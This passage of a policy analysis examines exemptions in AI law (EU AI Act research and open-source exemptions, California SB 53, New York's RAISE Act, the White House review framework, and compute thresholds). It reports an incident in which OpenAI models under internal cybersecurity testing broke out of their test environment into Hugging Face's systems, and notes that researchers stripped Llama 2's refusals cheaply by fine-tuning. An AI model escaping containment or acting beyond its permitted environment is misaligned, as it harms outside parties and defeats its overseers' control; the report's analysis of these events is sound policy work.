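Even if Article 2(1) covers internal deployment, Article 2(6) could still exempt some of it, because it excludes tools built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. Recital 25 mentions "product-oriented" research separately, which suggests that it differs from scientific research and that only scientific research remains exempt after a system enters service.

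The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo borrows the distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It counts pilot plants and improvements to a production process as product research. By analogy, scientific research would include training a small model to behave badly so that researchers can study the fault, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. Work on a better training pipeline or more efficient use of chips would be product research, even if the company never sold the model that did the work.

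The analogy to chemicals law helps with the easy cases, but a company has good arguments against it in the others. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific despite its size. A company would naturally cite EU data protection law instead, which describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, with no limit on scale. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a short version of the memorandum, accepts that the Commission might choose a wider definition that includes very large AI projects.

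A model's purpose is also hard to determine. Suppose an internal model develops a new theory of learning, and a year later the company uses that theory to train its next product. The research may have been purely scientific when the model did it. Following the International Court of Justice's approach to whaling would help here, because it would mean examining the model's workload. If thousands of engineers use a model every day to write product code, a few scientific experiments cannot explain the scale of its use.

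The exemption in Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", so a company might also try to use it by building a research-only system around a general-purpose model. Pistillo leaves open whether the system would be exempt when the model inside it is not. The answer affects the model too, because Pistillo reads recital 97 to mean that the model comes under the Act when the system enters into service. If the system is exempt, the company can argue that the model never reached the market.

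A company could instead claim that an unreleased model is still in development and therefore exempt under Article 2(8). Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when a system enters service, including inside the company. That is the better reading, but it may be hard to tell when a model has entered service. Engineers can use one version of a model for real work while colleagues are still training it, and the Act does not specify which of these activities still count as development.

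### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act's model rules. Its safety chapter applies before release, requiring signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including its development. They may continue to develop or use the model only if they find the risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. In a report on each model, signatories describe how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also outline how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

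These commitments apply to models that the Act covers. If a company releases a model, the commitments also cover the earlier months of internal use. If it never releases the model, they apply only if an argument like Pistillo's succeeds. A company that wanted to avoid them would therefore have some reason to keep its strongest model private and sell a smaller one trained on that model's outputs.

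In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI put the EU rules to a practical test. While the company was testing the cybersecurity skills of some of its models in-house, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office as well as the public. The Act may not have required OpenAI to tell the Office, because a company could argue that Article 2(8) exempts tests before release.

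### California and New York name internal use

California's SB 53 avoids most of these difficulties because it mentions internal use directly. Large frontier developers, the companies with the heaviest duties under the law, must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

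Under SB 53, these developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they report to the office. The state's public records law does not apply to the summaries. SB 53 has no exemption for AI research, so a company cannot avoid the law by describing its internal work as research.

The duties are still fairly light. The company chooses its own methods, writes the assessment and submits only a summary, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the model's use. The company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified. This is consistent with LawAI's remark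 that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's provisions on internal use. Large frontier developers will send their summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the 15 days California allows.

### The British proposal

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models, so it is not guaranteed access before release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. One is insufficient control over training, companies' internal use of models before release, and containment, the measures that keep a model from acting outside its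 permitted environment. The committee recommends that the government close this gap and calls for containment that authorities can enforce.

The committee also recommends legal powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment, which would matter just as much for unreleased models. Without access, officials would have to rely on the company's description of a model nobody else can examine. The committee acknowledges that most of the strongest models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could more easily control what those companies do in their London offices than at home. The recommendations do not bind the government.

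### Objections to regulating unreleased models

Companies have a strong interest in secrecy. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The details that would help a regulator judge the danger would often also help a competitor, and a government office that collected them from every leading company would attract spies.

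Confidential disclosure would meet part of this objection. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to tell the federal government in confidence how far they have automated their own research. It would also let the government ask a court to halt a system's development, internal deployment or external use if other safeguards failed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo report, suggests that companies reveal more about their internal systems in return for access to energy and help with security.

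METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can study sensitive data without publishing it. But the access was voluntary, and Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A regulator with a legal right to the data could have insisted on the check.

How much a rule slows research depends on what it requires. Companies train and modify models constantly, so requiring approval for each internal version would delay safety experiments as well as products. A quarterly summary takes much less work, especially for a company that already writes risk reports. California's focus on extensive internal use also leaves room for small experiments, and the EU could protect those by reading Article 2(6) narrowly.

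The evidence of harm is still limited. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and faster research does not in itself injure anyone. Lorica notes that much of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work. But the Hugging Face breach harmed an outside organisation while the models were still in internal testing. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. One breach is weak grounds for requiring a licence before any internal use. It better supports compulsory incident reports and outside inspection, since the companies hold most of the evidence that could show whether stricter rules are necessary.

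## Exemptions for open-source and open-weight models

A company releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and change it, so the company no longer controls every copy. An open-source release also requires a licence that lets people use, study, modify and share the model. The EU's exemption depends on that licence, while the framework the White House completed in August 2026 exempts any US model with open weights.

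Unlike exemptions for research or defence, exemptions for open-source and open-weight models depend on how a developer releases a model, whatever its purpose. A general-purpose model can therefore qualify with all its abilities intact.

### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate open-source rules for finished systems and for the models inside them. Article 2(12) excludes systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. An open-source program that ranks job applicants has the same duties as a commercial one, and an open-source chatbot must still tell people that they are talking to a machine. The software that remains exempt, such as spam filters and photo sorters, would have almost no duties under the Act anyway, so the exemption probably matters most as reassurance for volunteers.

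Under Article 25, companies that supply components for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give its provider information and technical access. Those who publish components under an open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The exemption for general-purpose models, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), has more effect. It lifts three duties, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

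| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
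| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Never applied | Applies |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the exemption on the grounds that published weights and design information already give much of the transparency that the waived documents are meant to provide. They reveal little about what data the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright still apply.

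Lifting the documentation duties moves some work to other companies. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on an open-source model must meet all the high-risk duties for its tool, but the Act gives it no right to more information about the model than the developer chose to publish. Lifting the duty to appoint an EU representative makes enforcement harder. If a developer in China or the United States has no representative, the Commission has nobody in the EU to contact about the copyright policy or the training-data summary.

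Models with systemic risk lose the exemption entirely. The Commission presumes systemic risk above a set amount of training compute, and it can designate a model below that level. Publishing a model can replace some paperwork, but it does not show whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Act's preamble adds that safety measures may be harder to apply once an open-source model is released, so the authorities need early notice. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute level. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the duties continue until the Commission agrees.

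Some of the EU's duties for AI providers fit open-weight models badly. Protecting a model's weights against theft is pointless once they are published, and under the EU's Code of Practice a signatory's security commitments for a model end at that point. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market. The provider could delete its download page, but copies on other people's computers would keep working. The same problem arises if the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk months after its release.

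### What the Commission accepts as open

Many companies call their models open, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines set conditions for the exemption, covering the licence, payment and what the developer publishes. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to share their versions on similar terms. A developer may add restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. The developer may also verify users' identities if this does not discriminate by, for example, country of origin. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users.

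The developer cannot charge for the model. The Commission counts it as charging if, for example, the developer gives academics free use but charges businesses, requires users to buy support, or offers the model only on its own website with advertisements. Requiring personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data solely for the model's security. The developer may sell optional services, including a premium version with extra features.

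Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The developer can keep the training data and training code secret but, like every provider, must publish a summary of the training data.

Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that easily meets the licence condition. It lets anyone use, change, share and sell the material, provided that they keep the legal notices and mark their changes.

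Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 fails the Commission's test for open-source models. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The Commission's guidelines give almost exactly this condition as an example of what disqualifies a licence. Meta's terms also withhold rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. Llama 4 is still an open-weight model, because anyone who accepts the terms can download the weights.

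The Chinese company Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is a harder case. It copies the permissive MIT licence but also requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Under the guidelines, conditions based on the number of users count against a licence, but developers may require credit. Kimi K2's licence probably passes, because even the largest company needs no permission and pays nothing.

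As with the research exemptions, the provider decides for itself whether it qualifies and files nothing. But a licence is public, so a competitor or regulator can check the claim quickly, whereas checking a claim of "sole purpose" requires a laboratory's internal records. A developer can also easily end the exemption for future models by releasing them under stricter terms, though people who have the old version keep their rights to it.

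### The White House framework of August 2026

California's and New York's frontier AI laws make no exception for open-weight models. California's SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify and copy. The federal government did make an exception for open-weight models when it designed a system of voluntary testing.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for government review of the most advanced models before release. White House officials presented the framework to AI companies on 4 August. It covered only closed US models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Participation is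 voluntary, but industry executives have said that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later.

The White House did not publish the framework, so the details come from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The review takes place in the 30 days before release, when the company must limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Under another clause, the framework does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

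A developer that intends to publish its weights therefore has nothing to submit and no remaining duties under the framework. It is less clear what could end the exemption. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models could face review after a breakthrough in capability. Nobody has publicly specified how large that breakthrough would have to be.

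In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers are exempt for now, but they cannot see the rules that might later apply to them. The White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

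The exemption's main weakness is its timing. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can switch it off. On 12 June, for example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time and disabled both models for everyone. No such order could have disabled weights that people had already downloaded. Restricting released models would therefore achieve little, so the clause about them is sensible. But for the same reason, review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, and the framework omits such review too.

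### Chinese open models

Ramkumar's sources described an exemption for US companies, but Chinese open models also escape review. The framework relies on developers who want to cooperate with the US government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed US companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, expected the exemption to help Chinese open-source companies.

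That prediction is hard to test because Chinese models were already spreading for another reason. They are cheaper than the closed US models and good enough for many tasks. In October 2026, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

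By November the administration was considering a rule that would require companies to disclose their use of these models. Airbnb, for example, would have to state on its website that it uses Qwen for customer service. Officials had not formally proposed the rule or restricted the models. A disclosure rule would at least apply to companies within US jurisdiction, but it would tell the public only where a model came from, which is a poor substitute for testing its safety.

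### California's age-assurance law and the question of control

In September 2026 California revised a law that raises the same problem outside AI. Starting in January 2027, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating-system providers to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. These duties suit Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, the open-source operating system, and some versions have no central accounts.

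The amending law, AB 1856, addresses this in two ways (GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026). An operating-system provider has the duty only if its system has an account setup feature. The definition of a provider also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater reports in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) that Colorado adopted a similar approach. Slater concludes from these changes that, in general, duties should depend on what a company actually knows and controls, and does not think openness alone should exempt anyone.

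Only the first of the two changes follows that principle. A project without accounts cannot ask users their ages, so it has no duty. The second change depends on the licence. A large company that sold tablets with an open-source operating system and required every customer to open an account could collect ages as easily as Apple, yet the wording appears to exempt it. Before the bill passed, the digital rights group EFF welcomed the exemption but said it was unclear how the law would treat an open-source system inside a commercial product, and the final text does not clarify this.

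For AI, a rule based on control would give companies different duties. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers can watch for misuse and close accounts. The model's original developer cannot do this once people have downloaded the weights, so requiring it to monitor users makes little sense. But the developer has complete control of the model before release and can test it then. Slater's principle thus supports exempting open developers from many duties after release, but not from testing before it.

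Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, shows why some duties need adjusting. It requires a developer to revoke the licence of a company that removes a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the AI company Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are permanent and irrevocable. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, replied that none of these companies releases a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence, and that the GPL, a common open-source licence, already deals with conflicting legal duties. But the GPL does so by requiring anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal duty to stop distributing the software. That would remove the software from circulation, so the companies had a reasonable case for changing the duty.

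### The case for exempting open models

The broadest statement of the case for open weights is an industry letter of 24 July 2026, led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August. He reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government, after its action against Fable 5, from limiting open models on safety grounds. Google and OpenAI signed within days even though they mostly sell closed models. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

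The signatories argue that closed models are not automatically safer, since they can also fail or be breached. In the version Microsoft (2026) published, they warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and weakens competition. They also argue that open weights let many more researchers find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

The argument that open weights help researchers is strong. Outsiders can query a closed model through its public interface, but they usually cannot inspect its internal computations or repeat an experiment after the company replaces the model. With open weights they can do both. However, published weights do not reveal what data the developer used, and attackers can study them too.

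Companies' use of open-weight models also provides evidence for the value of local control. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it had substantially retrained Qwen to meet its own standards and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure. Airbnb said it ran its Chinese models only through approved US service providers, which kept its data separate. Neither company needs to send its data to the model's developer, and the developer cannot later withdraw the model or raise its price.

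Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people use to run downloaded models. That does not make their arguments wrong, but they mostly concern the benefits of open models, and a month of testing would only delay those benefits. A better argument for the exemption is that the review procedure would not suit many open developers. A project with contributors in several countries could hardly lock its model in a secure facility and restrict its own contributors' access for 30 days. Small teams may also lack the staff to deal with several government agencies. These are good reasons to design a lighter test for open models, especially those from small developers, but weaker reasons to exempt a company like Meta or Nvidia, which could afford the full procedure.

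### Releases that nobody can undo

The main argument against the exemption is that publication is permanent. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The House of Commons committee that called for controls on unreleased models in November 2026 also considered irreversible release in its report. Officials could use the committee's proposed power to restrict or halt deployment against a closed model at any time, but it would have little effect on an open-weight model after the day of publication.

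Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. In 2023 the researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from Llama 2, then one of the best open-weight models, using one graphics chip and a budget of less than $200. Thomson Reuters relied on the same freedom to retrain Qwen for a legitimate purpose.

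EU law does little about people who remove a model's safeguards. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guide is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could still argue that the change significantly increased the systemic risk, but it would first have to find the person responsible. Criminal law applies to any harm the modified model causes, usually after the harm has occurred.

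To publish weights safely, a developer has to assume that its safeguards will fail and test the model without them. The EU's rules for systemic risk can require such tests. The White House framework requires nothing from open developers, so they decide whether to test.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The exemption would be easier to defend if open models were much weaker than closed ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) wrote in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open models did not yet match the most advanced US models. That was still true at the end of 2026, but the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trailed the best public closed models by only months. The gap is wider if unreleased models from the leading US companies are included.

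The delay of some months before open models match the best closed ones is valuable because software companies can use the closed models to find and fix security flaws before everyone has similar abilities. Because of this delay, exempting today's open models probably adds less danger than exempting today's strongest closed models would.

But an open model can be dangerous even if it lags behind the best closed models. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to Hugging Face's analysis, which Mitchell cites. If open models keep pace, people may be able to download a model with comparable skills in 2027. It would be well behind the best closed models by then, but nobody could monitor or stop every copy.

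Even without the open-weight exemption, the White House framework would not cover an open model that trails the best closed ones, because it applies only to "state-of-the-art" capabilities, and that standard rises with every new closed model. The EU presumes systemic risk above a fixed amount of training compute, so more open models will lose their exemption as developers use more compute, unless the Commission raises the threshold. A fixed test of dangerous abilities would be more direct. Officials could record which abilities led them to review closed models in August 2026, and end the exemption for any planned open release that has those abilities, even if the best closed models are far more capable by then.

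## Thresholds that leave out smaller models, small companies and universities

A threshold exempts everything below a chosen number. The developer needs no particular purpose, licence or official approval to qualify, and the exemption lasts until the model or the company exceeds that number. Legislators mostly use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because larger training runs have usually produced more capable models. Revenue thresholds are instead meant to spare companies that could not easily pay for compliance.

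The compute figures are easier to judge as time and money. If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of them would take between nine and ten months and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. On the same assumptions, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million and 10^23 about $140,000.

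### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Duties for general-purpose models, such as a training-data summary |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Presumption of systemic risk, which brings safety tests, incident reports and cybersecurity duties |
| EU AI Act | A modification using more than a third of the original model's compute | The company that made the modification takes on a provider's duties |
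| California and New York | 10^26 operations | The model is a frontier model and its maker a frontier developer |
| California and New York | $500 million in annual revenue, for a company that is already a frontier developer | The heaviest duties, including a published safety framework |

The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. It is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, so it leaves out most student and hobby projects. The figure is only a guide, because the Act's definition depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission therefore leaves out some models that exceed it, such as those built only to transcribe speech, sharpen images, play games or forecast the weather. A transcription model doesn't count as general-purpose even if it produces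 text and took 10^24 operations to train, because it performs only one task.

The Act sets the threshold at 10^25, but the Commission can designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of business users. California's law gives no official a similar power, so a model under 10^26 stays exempt no matter how capable it is.

If a company modifies someone else's model and doesn't know how much compute the original took, it should, under the Commission's guidelines, compare the compute it used for the modification with a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that third is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

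California counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.) The law can apply to a company months before its model is finished, because it covers companies that have only "initiated the training", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

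The revenue test counts the income of a company and its affiliates for the previous calendar year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a large company can't avoid it by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has no product to sell yet would stay in the lighter tier. In California, developers in that tier must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

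### From SB 1047 to the present laws

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener used the same threshold in a bill, SB 1047, and added the condition that training had cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down, undergo yearly outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

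Eight members of Congress from California intervened in the state debate (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the threshold itself, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

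Newsom then convened a group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group considered compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, though best combined with others. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 based on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The new bill kept the 10^26 compute threshold from the bill Newsom had vetoed, but replaced the cost condition with the separate revenue tier. Its duties were also much lighter, since developers mainly had to disclose how they managed risk. Newsom signed it. The objection to the compute threshold still applied, but a dangerous model left out by it would now escape a reporting requirement rather than an audit and a duty of care.

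New York took a similar approach. The RAISE Act as first signed based its threshold on the cost of compute, but Governor Hochul secured the legislature's agreement to use revenue instead, the National Law Review reports. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold depends on the harm an incident causes, so a lower compute cutoff would not have made the break-in reportable. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to dangerous conduct by models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

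### New York's exemption for universities

The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that gives New York's universities shared computing power. California has no equivalent exemption.

Few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold already protects most academic work in both states, and the exemption has little effect today. The exemption would matter a great deal to a university that did complete such a run, because large universities have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Stanford, for example, takes in several billion dollars a year and would probably count as a large frontier developer in California if it trained a frontier model.

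The university itself decides, at least at first, whether its project is academic research. A company doing the same research would not qualify, but a company that paid for the work might still benefit if the university trained the model.

The exemption becomes harder to apply when the university transfers the model. Before the March 2026 amendment, the exemption applied only if the university did not later transfer its work, according to PYMNTS. Under that earlier text, a company that acquired full rights to a frontier model also took on the developer's duties.

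An express rule of this kind matters because the definitions alone would give an odd result. Suppose a university trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and sells it to a software company. The company could argue that it is not a frontier developer because it has not trained anything. Selling the model is unlikely to count as academic research, so the duties might fall on the university after it had lost control of the model. If the company then fine-tuned the model, the count of operations would include the original training run, and the company would probably become a frontier developer too, though it is uncertain how much fine-tuning that would take. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act and could settle who is responsible at each stage.

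### A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would cost about $83 million on the assumptions above. Its compute is six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but 60 percent of the California and New York threshold.

| Law | Duties for this model | Does it matter who trained it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The full set for general-purpose models with systemic risk | No, the duties apply whatever the company's revenue |
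| California's SB 53 | None | Only for the developer's other models |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Only for the developer's other models |

In the EU, an open-source licence would not remove any of these duties. Another company that modified the model would take on a provider's duties if the modification used more than 2 × 10^25 operations.

The result in California depends on two separate definitions, one for models and one for developers. If a start-up trained this model and nothing larger, neither the model nor the start-up would come under SB 53. The same is true of a company with $2 billion in revenue, because revenue counts only for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. If a third company had also trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, it would be a large frontier developer, but its duties would concern the larger model. It could release the smaller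 one as its main product without publishing the report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promised to test every highly capable model, the state might try to enforce that promise even for a model too small to count as a frontier model. The company would have a reasonable defence, since the law describes the framework as applying to frontier models.

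The developer can lose the exemption by continuing to train. Another 4.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26. A company that planned the extra training from the start would be a frontier developer as soon as it began the first run.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, most observers assumed that the leading models were above the 10^26 threshold or soon would be. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) cited outside analysts who thought that only a few models exceeded it, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie expected models from other major laboratories to exceed it soon.

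On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributed much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to a clarification relayed in backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. California also counts reinforcement learning, so these models fall below its threshold.

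SB 53 can still apply to Anthropic despite the disclosure, because the company remains a large frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. The disclosure covers only "most" of its models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic also publishes safety reports on its models voluntarily. But the law's reporting requirement for new frontier models would not apply to most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, which is a serious failure for a law about the most capable AI.

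Outsiders could not have worked this out themselves. Nesov first guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. A regulator relying on public estimates would have made the same mistake and, in this case, regulated too much.

As algorithms improve, each operation produces more capability, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations in December 2026 would match one trained with about 1.1 × 10^26 when Newsom signed SB 53 fourteen months earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, which would make the model equivalent to one trained with roughly 5 × 10^26.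 On either figure, the model is exempt even though it has the ability that legislators had in mind when they chose the threshold.

As companies buy more computing power, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that forecasts based on public compute estimates may be too high, but the number of models above these thresholds will probably still rise. A law with a fixed threshold can therefore burden the developer of an inefficient older model while missing an efficient new one.

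A model below the threshold is not necessarily safer. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models would have fallen outside California's law in 2025. US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and to users bypassing their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to report each year, beginning in 2027, on whether the law's definitions are still appropriate. The department can recommend a new threshold, but the legislature would have to enact it. Revising the threshold is becoming more urgent because the state is considering stricter duties. Newsom ordered agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework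 is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards in November. If those standards reuse the 10^26 definition, models below it will be exempt from the stricter duties as well as from publishing a report.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer get much of a large model's ability with less compute. The developer gives the large model, called the teacher, millions of questions and records its answers, then trains a smaller model, called the student, to produce similar answers. Because the student does not learn only from raw text, it can learn faster and from better examples.

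A rough calculation shows how this affects the thresholds. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), while generating text takes about two. Suppose a student model with 100 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters.

- Training the student takes about 3 × 10^24 operations.
- Generating the text takes the teacher about 10^25.
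- Together they come to 1.3 × 10^25.

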